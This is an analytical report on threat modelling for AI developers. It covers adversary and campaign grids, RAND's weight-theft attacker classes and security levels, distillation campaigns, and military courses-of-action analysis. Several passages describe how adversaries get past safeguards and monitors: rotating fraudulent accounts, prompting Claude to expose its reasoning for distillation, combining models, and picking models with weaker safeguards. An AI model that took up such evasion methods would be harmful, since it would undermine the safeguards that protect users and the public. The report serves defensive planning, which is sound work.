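| Firm working for hire | Covert influence | Open-weight model on own machines |
| State service | Surveillance of people | |
| | Biological or chemical weapon | |

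Five adversaries, six objectives and four routes make 120 cells. Many of these are implausible, duplicate another cell or lie outside the developer's control. The analyst should set the rules for discarding cells before reviewing them, to avoid the temptation to discard whatever would be expensive to prevent.

| Rule for discarding a cell | Cells it removes | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adversary has no plausible reason to pursue the objective | Criminal rings seeking influence or a biological or chemical weapon; firms seeking such a weapon | 12 | 108 |
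| The adversary could not get access by that route | Vetted access for individuals, small groups and rings, unless they seek a biological or chemical weapon | 14 | 94 |
| The developer has no control over the model | All remaining open-weight cells | 27 | 67 |
| Another cell describes the same campaign under a different account | Accounts in the adversary's own name | 27 | 40 |
| One such campaign would do too little harm | Lone individuals seeking influence or surveillance | 2 | 38 |

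Applying the rules takes some judgement. A criminal ring could in principle threaten a city with a disease, but it has cheaper ways to extort money. A ring that sells propaganda counts as a firm for hire. The rules make an exception for vetted access because a single radicalised scientist might pass the checks. A dishonest security professional might also pass them, so a developer that relies on job titles should restore some of the deleted cells. Stalking, which can ruin or end a life, is discarded here but covered in the separate scenario for many unconnected users. The analyst should record the reason for each deletion, so that one contrary case is enough to restore a cell.

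Thirty-eight campaigns are still too many to work through here. The following three differ widely in what they need from a model:

- **The fraud ring.** About 25 people with defined roles use rented accounts to run false romances in several languages and take the victims' savings.
- **The state espionage service.** Hundreds of trained staff, with years to spend, use stolen accounts to help steal designs and correspondence from companies that supply an army.
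- **The small group.** The three people from the earlier testing example, who want to cause mass harm with a biological agent, use a rented account here instead of an open-weight model.

### Where a model helps most

Once a campaign is on the list, the developer has to find the steps where its model would make the most difference. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out a procedure for this in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, as well as records of break-ins, and picked seven common types of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks through unknown software flaws. They then looked for the phases of each attack that take a lot of resources, designed tests for those phases, and proposed scoring a model by how much it could reduce the resources needed.

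Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's specialists in attacking computer systems to estimate the cost of each phase of thirteen major attacks since 2010, including the WannaCry ransomware of 2017 and SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage campaign that went through a software supplier. The estimates were for a Google expert of median skill repeating each phase without AI. The researchers defined a bottleneck as any phase that took at least 10 per cent of an attack's total resources.

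| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck, out of 13 | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the weapon | 9 | 36% |
| Studying the target | 7 | 19% |
| Acting on the objective | 5 | 18% |
| Exploiting a weakness | 4 | 10% |
| Delivering the weapon | 4 | 8% |
| Controlling the intrusion | 3 | 6% |
| Installing something lasting | 2 | 3% |

The top two rows are probably more reliable than the third. Without SolarWinds, the average share for acting on the objective falls from 18 to 11 per cent, and its average cost falls from $525,000 to $16,500. The 10 per cent threshold is also rather low for a chain of seven phases, because if all seven cost the same, each would make up 14 per cent of the total and count as a bottleneck.

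The shares allow a rough estimate of how many more attacks an attacker could afford with a model's help. If a phase takes a share *s* of the cost and a model cuts the cost of that phase by a fraction *c*, the attack costs 1 − *sc* times as much as before. The same budget then pays for 1/(1 − *sc*) times as many attacks. Even if a model made preparing the weapon free, 64 per cent of the average cost would remain, so an attacker could afford only about 1.6 times as many attacks. A model that cut the cost of every phase by 90 per cent would allow ten times as many. GTG-1002 was closer to the second case, because the model worked on nearly every phase. As agents become better at carrying out whole attacks, developers will learn less from testing single bottlenecks and will need to test complete attack chains as well.

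Rodriguez and colleagues tested an early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 challenges. That score is now out of date, but the results also showed a lasting weakness in how models were tested. Most cyber tests of the time concentrated on exploiting software flaws, yet the model succeeded in 40 per cent of the tests of avoiding detection and only about 6 per cent of those on exploitation. A developer that had tested only exploitation would have missed the area where its model was most useful.

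Their method measures cost to a skilled attacker, so developers have to adapt it for other adversaries. The fraud ring's largest expense is staff who write messages all day. Developers should therefore test how long a model can keep up a false identity and how many victims it can handle at once, rather than whether one message is convincing.

The state service has every skill it needs but too few analysts, so a test of whether the model teaches a missing skill would find no uplift. For this adversary, the developer needs to measure how much more stolen material the same staff could get through with the model. In one Anthropic test, models examined invented social media posts to work out which accounts belonged to the same person. A person would need two and a half hours just to read the median sample of about 37,000 words, while Mythos Preview delivered its whole assessment in about 11 minutes.

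A step's cost is a poor measure of how hard it is for the small group. A beginner may be unable to complete a laboratory step at any price the group could pay, even if an expert could do it cheaply. The developer therefore has to estimate how much the model raises the chance of completing such a step, as in the earlier example of the gang with one hard step out of five. The hard part for these three people is probably doing the practical work and recognising why an experiment has failed, so tests should concentrate on troubleshooting rather than textbook facts.

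### Campaigns that use several models

The rule that removed the open-weight cells is seriously flawed because it assumes that a campaign uses only one model. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found that combinations of the models of that time could produce harmful material at much higher rates than any of the models alone, even when each was safe by itself. A frontier model could contribute to the harm without giving a harmful answer. They concluded that developers should test their models in combination with others as well as alone.

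In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it was increasingly disrupting adversaries who used more than one AI model. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes a Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for another company's video model, and a group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to research phishing automation they wanted to run on DeepSeek. OpenAI also confirmed that it had disrupted an actor that Anthropic had reported separately. These cases show that adversaries divide their work between models, though not necessarily to get around safeguards. Some may use whichever model is best or cheapest for each job.

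Monitoring can catch some of this misuse. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a monitor that looks for patterns across a user's separate conversations instead of judging each one alone. The monitor helped, but adversaries could still often evade it.

It is easier to keep the 38 campaigns and note which model the adversary would use at each step than to add every combination of routes to the grid. The fraud ring, for example, might use a closed model for fluent conversation and an open-weight one for anything the closed model refuses. Four routes can be combined in 15 ways, counting each route by itself, so the full grid would have 5 × 6 × 15 = 450 cells, too many to manage. Noting the model used at each step also corrects the baseline for uplift. The developer should ask what its model adds for an adversary who already has the best open-weight model,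 since almost anyone can download it.

### Checking the list against events

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 forecast by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 co-authors, helps show what a careful list can miss. It looked about five years ahead and grouped threats into digital, physical and political security. Most of what it described has since happened in some form.

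| Harm area | The 2018 forecast | Reported by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion | Automated hacking and discovery of flaws | Agents that carry out much of an intrusion |
| Fraud | Chatbots that win trust in long conversations | AI personas posing as people on dating apps |
| Covert influence | Automated, personalised propaganda | Invented journalists and a fake research centre |
| Surveillance | States automating it to suppress dissent | Adversaries using Claude for surveillance |
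| Conventional weapons | AI inside drones and other weapons | Adversaries using general models to write weapons software |
| Biological weapons | Not among the listed threats | Dual-use research whose purpose nobody could establish |

The forecast even included copying a company's model by querying it, which belongs with attacks on developers. Its clearest omission was AI help with biological weapons, now a central concern of most developers' frameworks. It was partly right about conventional weapons. The 2018 forecast predicted that AI would steer the drone, whereas the more recent problem is a general-purpose model that writes the steering software. This matters to developers because an adversary can now use an ordinary coding product instead of a specialised military system. The weapons cases came after the five years that the forecast covered, though.

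The 120-cell grid has the same gap, since the only weapons it covers are biological and chemical. Anthropic's investigators found adversaries using Claude for conventional weapons software, including work on aerial drones, and the company then introduced classifiers to block such requests. Its researchers tested how well models could write flight software for a simulated drone. Opus 5's software hit a parked, easily visible vehicle in 80 per cent of launches, compared with 15 per cent for Kimi K3, an open-weight model. No model's software could reliably hit a camouflaged or evading vehicle.

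These results come entirely from simulation, and Anthropic did not measure uplift. It regards the results as a minimum because the models had no internet access and no human partner. That is reasonable for the software, but a group that wants a working weapon must also get materials, build the hardware and make it work outdoors. Real misuse had already occurred, however, and that is enough reason to add conventional weapons to the grid as a seventh objective. This adds 20 cells, and the rules exclude all but 7 of them, which raises the number of campaigns from 38 to 45.

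Developers can run the same check regularly by trying to place every newly reported case in a cell. Some cases will need careful reading, such as the operation that OpenAI's February 2026 report listed under "virtual targeting", a heading that could fit several of the grid's objectives. If analysts can place all of 60 cases, they can be about 95 per cent confident that no more than 5 per cent of similar cases lack a cell, since the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. This estimate requires a random sample, which published cases are not, and it does not cover kinds of campaign that have never been tried. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) treats the set of harmful intents as "unknowable in advance", so no developer can prove that its list is complete.

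A developer can still commit to looking for what is missing from its list, but few have done so in public. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for identifying risks was 16 per cent, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 32 per cent. A developer that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 47 per cent.

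Nine of the twelve scored zero for commitments to find previously unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10 per cent. Most frameworks cover two to four kinds of risk, usually with no explanation for leaving out the rest. Only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or the steps leading to harm, and no developer published estimates of how probable or severe its scenarios were. OpenAI has since dropped its earlier framework's commitment to a dedicated effort to identify new categories of risk.

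Stelling and colleagues scored what companies promise in their frameworks, but a company may do more than it publicly promises. The scores also involve judgement, and SaferAI had helped to write one of the frameworks, G42's. Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which has since been replaced. Anthropic's discovery of weapons misuse shows that a developer can find a new kind of harm without a strong public commitment to look for it, although Anthropic found it by catching people who had already begun.

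## Listing campaigns against the developer

Some adversaries attack the developer of the model. They may want the model, something else the developer holds, or only to do damage. Most such campaigns have one of six objectives, and the developer would learn of some campaigns much sooner than others.

| What the adversary wants | What it gains | How the developer might find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A copy to run without supervision | Perhaps never, since the original stays in place |
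| Training methods | Research that took others years | A rival makes sudden progress |
| Customer data | Secrets to sell or to use for extortion | A ransom demand arrives |
| Access at another's expense | Use of the model under somebody else's name | A customer disputes a bill |
| A corrupted model | A hidden fault in a system that others trust | Perhaps only when the adversary exploits the fault |
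| An interrupted service | A ransom, revenge or a setback for a competitor | Immediately |

A developer that relied on its own incident records would therefore worry too much about interruptions and too little about stolen weights.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) examines the theft of weights, drawing on interviews with more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It focuses on weights because a thief who takes them gets the product of all the data, computing and research without paying for any of it. Training Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million, while running a model of that period cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens.

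RAND sorts attacks into five classes by "operational capacity", or OC.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
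| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, in a handful of priority operations |

These classes describe operations rather than the organisations that run them. Even the most powerful states mount very few OC5 operations, but RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. If a state aimed ten OC4 operations at one developer, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of success, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one succeeded.

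Unlike Zhang's profiles, these classes give each attacker a single rating. RAND puts insiders in OC3 because stopping them takes about as much investment as stopping a criminal syndicate. But an insider may have no team, little money and no hacking skill, only permission to be in the building.

RAND lists 38 ways to get a model's weights, in nine categories. An attacker can run unauthorised code on the developer's machines, use someone else's credentials, break the access control system, or avoid it by finding a less secure copy. Attackers can also exploit weaknesses specific to AI, such as how much a model's answers reveal about it, intercept data, break into a building, tamper with a supplier's product, or bribe or blackmail an employee. In an attack tree these would be alternative branches, so strong protection against one does not make up for neglecting another. Eight of the routes are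 probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 attackers but feasible for states, and a developer that plans only for criminals can easily overlook them.

Each class has a matching security level that would probably stop it.

| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Ordinary commercial security, such as multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Industry best practice throughout; weights kept only on servers |
| SL3 | Tightly restricted access to weights; a programme against insider threats; two independent layers of defence |
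| SL4 | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use; a constant search for unknown flaws; eight independent layers |

The extra layers should greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success, but only if the layers are independent. If they are, an attacker with a 20 per cent chance of getting through each layer has a 4 per cent chance of getting through two, a 0.16 per cent chance of getting through four and about a 1 in 400,000 chance of getting through eight. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the attacker recruits someone who can switch off every layer, the overall risk never falls below 1 per cent, however many layers the developer adds.

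Limiting output speed slows theft because the weights are so large. At one megabyte a second, copying out two terabytes takes 23 days, which gives the developer time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would interfere with legitimate work. The experts disagreed even more about the highest levels. Some believed that SL3 would stop anyone, while others believed that no system would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible".

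### Revisions since 2024

An adversary that wants to build its own models may prefer the developer's training methods to its model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scheme to these methods. It keeps the five classes of attacker but has a separate set of five security levels and a list of 44 attack routes, six of them new. Limiting output speed does little to protect these methods, because a useful one may fit on one page or in an employee's memory.

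The experts consulted were most worried about human sources, including employees who accidentally reveal information at a conference or over a drink. They thought even OC1 attackers could exploit exposed passwords or learn something from former staff. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a 2023 incident in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology.

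Information about unpublished methods can be very valuable to someone who steals it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, someone who stole two years of unpublished progress would need an eighth of the computing to reach the same performance.

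*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has also made RAND's top security level, SL5, more concrete. Published in March, the draft requirements aim to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, starting with whatever takes longest to arrange, such as secure buildings and new chip designs. They cover the data that goes into a model and the answers that come out, as well as weights and research, so they address corruption and copying in addition to theft. They put the weights on a network with no outside connections, which could work for a model that only the developer's own researchers use, but not for one that customers reach over the internet.

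Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can reliably detect data that an adversary has poisoned. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to work on hardware, software, staff and buildings together.

### Insiders and suppliers

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta's language model leaked online in 2023, and the head of Mistral AI confirmed a leak in January 2024. People with legitimate access can cause such a leak without breaking in. RAND did not design SL2 to stop them and calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a developer at that level.

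Some of its experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to a few dozen at most, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical. The number matters even if almost everyone is honest. If each person independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of a leak is 63 per cent with 1,000 people and 3 per cent with 30. Developers can reduce the risk without excluding as many people by providing software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them difficult.

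Insiders can include suppliers' staff, whom the developer may never have met. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day the company began a limited release of the model. In the grid of campaigns that use a model, these users would count as having vetted access, although they had bypassed the vetting.

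### Stolen and resold access

Adversaries who only want to use a model can steal an access key, as the ShinyHunters affiliates did, or buy access from a reseller. Anthropic describes proxy services that open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, then sell access to them in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. These services also use keys stolen from legitimate companies, which may then be billed for the usage and come under suspicion from the developer.

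Some resellers also make money from their customers' conversations. Anthropic says SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of exchanges with Claude from data vendors, and that Minimax ran a proxy service through a shell company. The service offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from Minimax or any other Chinese developer. Anthropic infers that the service was meant to collect training data. That is plausible, though a reseller might also leave out Chinese models because its customers can easily get them elsewhere.

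### The campaign attributed to Alibaba

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, and developers often use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. Anthropic calls it illicit when somebody does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission. Tom's Hardware reported that the company's first disclosure of such campaigns, in February 2026, involved 16 million exchanges. More than 13 million of them came from Minimax, which allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

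In September, Anthropic described a much larger campaign. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that makes the Qwen models. At its peak, the campaign generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. The operators used more accounts over the whole period, since one of their two main pools held nearly 5,000.

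The operators wanted Claude's reasoning, the working that a model produces before it answers. They added the same instruction to every request to make Claude write out this working, then turned the results into training data. Anthropic says the data helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. When Anthropic banned the first pool of accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to the second. Some of the accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so finding a fraudulent account did not by itself reveal who was behind it.

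At the peak, each account averaged no more than about 860 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds. A busy coding agent could plausibly match that rate, which would make the accounts hard to identify by volume alone. Anthropic therefore looks for links between accounts and tries to trace the accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time.

*Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reported an earlier count of 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 exchanges a day. If Anthropic counted in the same way both times, the average from 6 June to the end of July must have been at least 2.2 million a day. The operators may have sped up, or Anthropic may have since traced more of the traffic to them.

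Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to LBC's *Anthropic disrupted 'malicious use' of AI for cyberattacks, conventional weapons development* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that China has rejected the claims in a US advisory naming six Chinese firms. Anthropic can count exchanges in its own logs, but it has more difficulty finding out what happened to the answers. The operators also used Claude to help develop Alibaba's training infrastructure, which may have let investigators see more than they usually can.

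Safeguards against misuse can also discourage distillation. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, tried to copy the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable model, but Fable's safeguards degraded the results. Zhipu's employees switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker.

### Theft, breach of contract or misuse

The Alibaba case is hard to classify. Nobody took Claude's weights, and Anthropic still has everything it had before. Osmonbekov (2026) points out that current US export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic says copying its model through fake accounts violates its terms of service, which would make it a breach of contract.

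Three hypothetical customers help separate the issues. A student who pays for an account and trains a small model on 5,000 answers, against the terms, has done little more than break a contract. A company that does the same with stolen cards has also defrauded the cards' owners. An extremist group that distils a model to get one that will help with an attack is engaged in misuse, even if it paid for every answer. The Alibaba operators fall somewhere between the student and the company, since Anthropic mentions disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards in their case but not stolen cards.

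Anthropic argues that distillation is more than a commercial dispute because Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. In its research, distillation helped pass on dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the answers contained little about either subject. If that is right, operators who only want a better coding model may still increase the danger from everyone who later uses it. But this would be a side effect, so it wouldn't count as misuse in the sense of deliberate harm. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the argument.

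Critics can reply that AI developers have also trained models on other people's work without permission. In September 2025, Anthropic settled a copyright lawsuit for $1.5 billion, or around $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, after authors accused it of downloading their work from pirate libraries. The comparison weakens the moral complaint about copying, but it doesn't excuse using false identities or Xiaomi's conduct. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi fed its own users' conversations, including their names and company data, into Claude.

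A developer can list the campaign without deciding whether it was legally theft. The operators pursued one objective for months and adjusted when Anthropic blocked them, and the threat model has to account for that behaviour either way.

### Stating which adversaries to withstand

Outsiders cannot tell from a list of campaigns which ones the developer expects to stop. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires developers of the most capable models to state this in a "security goal" that specifies which threat actors their security should withstand. The goal must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, and it must take account of the models' current and expected capabilities. The developer must adopt measures that meet the goal. An example framework by METR (2025),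 based mainly on the Code, includes encrypting unreleased weights among such measures.

Naming the adversary is an improvement, but a name such as "organised criminals" leaves the adversary's resources unclear, a problem Zhang also found in descriptions of people who misuse models. RAND's classes would make those resources much clearer. A developer that promised to withstand OC3 would be promising to stop ten professionals with several months and $1 million, and an outside team could test that.

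Anthropic's May 2025 policy came fairly close to this. Stelling and colleagues quote its list of attackers, which includes criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The list roughly matches OC3, since it leaves out states that would design a new attack for one target. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard later. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's verdict on SL5 as a reason to doubt that one company could meet the highest requirements alone. Google DeepMind's framework has recommended levels from roughly SL2 to SL4, depending on a model's abilities, but these recommendations are not claims that the company has reached those levels.

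*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at about SL3 in practice. The breach through Anthropic's contractor casts some doubt on this, because SL3 requires a supplier's security to match the developer's own. Outsiders have little other evidence by which to judge the companies' security. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that the safety frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits.

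### When safeguards no longer apply

An attack on the developer can make it easier to misuse the model afterwards. How much easier depends on what the adversary obtains.

| What the adversary has | Trained refusals | Classifiers and monitoring | Identity checks and bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stolen or rented account | Still apply | Still apply | Point to the wrong person at first |
| A model distilled from the answers | Do not carry over reliably | Gone | Gone |
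| The weights | Remain until somebody trains them away | Gone | Gone |

The developer also cannot correct a stolen copy of the model. If it later discovers that the model gives dangerous help with a weapon, it can add a classifier to the version its customers use, but the stolen copy will still give that help.

The earlier grid left 45 campaigns for the developer to prepare for, after excluding those that used open-weight models, which the developer could not control. The developer could not control a stolen copy of its own model either, so the same rule would exclude all 45 campaigns if the adversary had one. The adversary would still need computers powerful enough to run the model, which may stop a lone individual but probably not an organised group.

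The number of people who benefit from stolen weights depends on who steals them. An intelligence service would probably keep the weights to itself, whereas a criminal might sell them and an activist might post them publicly. A theft by an OC2 attacker could therefore lead to more misuse than one by an OC5 attacker, even though the OC5 attacker is much harder to stop.

The original version of Anthropic's scaling policy required stronger protection against both weight theft and misuse for more capable models. Neither kind of protection is enough alone, as a rough calculation shows. If safeguards prevent 95 per cent of the harm a model could do, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the weights become public before any of it happens, the expected share of harm prevented falls to about 86 per cent. Safeguards that prevent 99 per cent would raise this to 89 per cent. Halving the risk of theft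 instead, with the original safeguards, would raise it to 90 per cent.

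## Military intelligence preparation and enemy courses of action

A developer with a list of campaigns that use its model or target the company knows who might act and what they would want. It still has to work out how each adversary would proceed and what the first signs would be. Army staffs face the same task before a battle, and the US Army's standard procedure for it is called *intelligence preparation of the battlefield*. The staff lists the enemy's possible *courses of action*, each a complete way the enemy could pursue its objective, and then decides what to watch for.

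The procedure comes from the Department of the Army's *Intelligence Preparation of the Battlefield* (2019), which the Army amended in January 2021. The Army revised the manual again in January 2024, changing "battlefield" to "operational environment", according to AbeBooks' *ATP 2-01.3 Intelligence Preparation of the Operational Environment*. The Lightning Press' *Joint Intelligence Preparation of the Operational Environment (JIPOE)* outlines much the same four steps for joint operations, in which several services fight together.

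### The four steps

The staff begins by defining the environment. It marks out the area where the commander will operate and a wider area of interest, where events could still affect the mission. It then identifies which features of the enemy, terrain, weather and civilian population matter, and notes gaps in its knowledge, which become the first requests for information.

In the second step, the staff describes how those features affect each side. For example, a river might force tanks towards a single bridge, or fog might ground aircraft. The staff may use assumptions where facts are missing, but it must tell the commander which conclusions depend on them.

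The third step is to evaluate the threat. For a conventional enemy, the staff starts with the *order of battle*, meaning the identity, strength, command structure and position of the enemy's units. It works out how the enemy prefers to fight when terrain doesn't constrain it, and which assets the enemy needs to succeed. The Army calls the result a threat model, a narrower use of the term than an AI developer's. The staff then adjusts the model to the facts. For example, a terrorist group that normally uses car bombs as a diversion can't do so if it has run out of explosives. If the model is wrong, the enemy may surprise the force with an ability the staff overlooked, or the staff may waste time preparing for one that doesn't exist.

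The staff waits until the fourth step to determine the enemy's courses of action. It identifies the enemy's likely objective and the functions needed to reach it. One part of the force carries out the decisive action, while other parts make that action possible, for instance by delaying reinforcements or keeping watch. These functions stay much the same from one battle to the next, but the means vary. The Department of the Army points out that the lookout may be an infantry platoon with thermal sensors or a civilian with a phone at a third-floor window. Analysts who look for anyone keeping watch are harder to deceive than those who look only for a platoon.

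### Choosing between courses

The staff keeps an enemy course of action on its list only if it passes the same five tests the staff applies to its own side's plans.

| Test | What the staff asks |
|---|---|
| Feasible | Does the enemy have the forces, time and space? |
| Acceptable | Would the enemy think the gain worth the cost and risk? |
| Suitable | Would it achieve the enemy's objective? |
| Distinguishable | Does it differ in substance from the other courses? |
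| Complete | Does it cover who would act, what they would do, when, where, how and why? |

The staff ranks the remaining courses from most to least likely. The *most likely* course usually offers the enemy the greatest advantage at the least risk, although an enemy may accept a large risk for something it badly wants. The *most dangerous* course most threatens the friendly plan, so it can change when the plan changes. A single course may be both. If time is short, the staff develops at least these two. The commander then approves a plan mainly to defeat the most likely course, with options in case the enemy chooses another. This approach is close to the mixture of capabilities and intentions that Kehm recommended in the 1950s.

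The manual illustrates the method with a story from *The Defence of Duffer's Drift*, by the British officer Ernest Swinton. A British lieutenant with 50 soldiers has to hold a river crossing against the Boers. The Boers' intelligence officer thinks the lieutenant will most probably leave the crossing undefended until the next day, because he is inexperienced and expects no attack before then. The lieutenant may instead dig in just beyond the crossing, fortify a village that overlooks it, or hide his men in the riverbed. The officer considers the riverbed least likely because it contradicts British doctrine, but he keeps it on the list because it would be very dangerous to the Boers. He recommends scouting the riverbed and the village to find out which course the lieutenant has chosen.

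The scouts would look for *indicators*, observable signs that an enemy has adopted or rejected a course of action. Staffs choose places where activity, or a lack of it, would distinguish one course from another, and estimate when each sign should appear. The Department of the Army lists dozens of indicators, but their value varies. Troops who clear lanes through their own obstacles are usually about to attack. But the list includes both increased radio traffic and radio silence as signs of an attack, and the Army warns that increased traffic may be a deception. Only ordinary traffic would then be evidence against an attack, so a staff can learn from radio traffic only if it knows what is ordinary for this enemy.

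### A worked example for a developer

Suppose a developer prepares, as an army staff would, for the state espionage service from the earlier grid, which uses stolen accounts to help it steal secrets from defence contractors.

The developer's area of operations is everything it controls, including its accounts, models, monitoring systems and the servers that hold the weights. Its area of interest also includes resellers, markets for stolen access keys, rival models, open-weight models and suppliers. It knows least about users hidden behind resellers and about customers whose conversations it has agreed not to keep.

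The developer then considers how this environment would affect the service. Strict classifiers on the strongest model may push the work onto weaker ones, as happened with one of the biology researchers. An agreement not to keep conversations helps hide the service. Limits on new accounts slow down anyone who has to keep opening them, but hardly affect someone using a key stolen from a long-standing customer.

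The developer has to evaluate the threat from earlier cases. The service can already break into networks, but it has too few analysts to read everything it steals. The GTG-1002 case showed that at least one state-sponsored group was willing to let a model do most of the work of an intrusion. The service can easily replace any one account, so losing its supply of accounts or the software that coordinates them would probably hurt it most.

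The developer might arrive at three courses of action:

1. **Reading.** The service breaks in by its usual methods and uses the model only to translate, sort and summarise what it has stolen.
2. **Intrusion.** It has agents built on the model carry out most of the break-ins, against many suppliers at once.
3. **Weight theft.** It steals the model's weights and does both kinds of work on its own computers.

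Weight theft barely passes the test of acceptability. Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones, so an intelligence service that wanted only the suppliers' secrets would have little reason to mount such an expensive operation. The developer still considers this course of action because the service could also use the weights for its other work.

The most likely course is probably to use the model for reading, since that relieves the shortage of analysts and gives the developer little to notice. Anthropic's September 2026 report is some evidence against this, since AI carried out or directed most of the cyber operations it describes, but Anthropic had picked unusual cases. Weight theft is the most dangerous course for a developer that relies on monitoring and bans, because neither works on a stolen copy. If the developer had already published the weights, it would have no monitoring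 to lose, and intrusion would be the most dangerous course.

| What the developer could observe | Reading | Intrusion | Weight theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked accounts process technical documents from several unrelated suppliers | Expected | Likely later | Not expected |
| Linked accounts ask for help examining several organisations' networks | Not expected | Expected | Possible |
| Unusual access to the weights, or suspicious approaches to staff and contractors | Not expected | Not expected | Expected |
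| The accounts turn out to be stolen | Expected | Expected | Possible |

Stolen accounts help the developer notice that something is wrong, but they don't distinguish reading from intrusion. When an indicator appears, the developer uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each course, multiplying its initial probability by the chance of seeing the indicator under that course, then dividing by the sum of the three products.

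Suppose it has linked some accounts to the service and gives reading a 60 per cent probability, intrusion 30 per cent and weight theft 10 per cent. It then finds requests for help examining several organisations' networks. If it expects such requests in 5 per cent of reading campaigns, 80 per cent of intrusion campaigns and 20 per cent of weight thefts, the probabilities change to about 10, 83 and 7 per cent. An indicator equally common under all three courses would leave the probabilities unchanged.

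An indicator also has to appear early enough for the developer to act on it. In the reading course, the documents reach the model only after the service has stolen them, so the developer can warn the suppliers but can't prevent the theft. Weight theft may leave more time. In the earlier example, copying the weights took 23 days, so a developer that checked outgoing traffic every week would have at least 16 days left to stop the copying if the check detected it.

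### Testing the transfer

In the example, the developer already knew the adversary's size, objective and shortage of analysts. Army staffs often have that advantage because they know whose forces they face. When the enemy is new, the Department of the Army tells them to open new files and rely heavily on the work of higher headquarters and other intelligence agencies. A developer has no higher headquarters, and the closest equivalents, governments and other AI companies, choose what to share. For most campaigns, the developer therefore has to analyse a class of adversaries and accept that its members will differ.

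An order of battle is even harder to replace. Battalions take a long time to build and each belongs to one army, but accounts are quick to open and may belong to anyone. The operators that Anthropic linked to Alibaba used thousands of accounts, while a reseller in one of the biology cases served many customers through a single account. Analysts therefore can't tell how many adversaries there are, or how strong they are, by counting accounts. The Army has a similar problem with what it calls irregular threats, such as insurgents and drug cartels, whose capabilities can change so fast that staffs have to reassess them continuously. Zhang's resource profiles are a reasonable substitute for an order of battle, but they give a range rather than a count.

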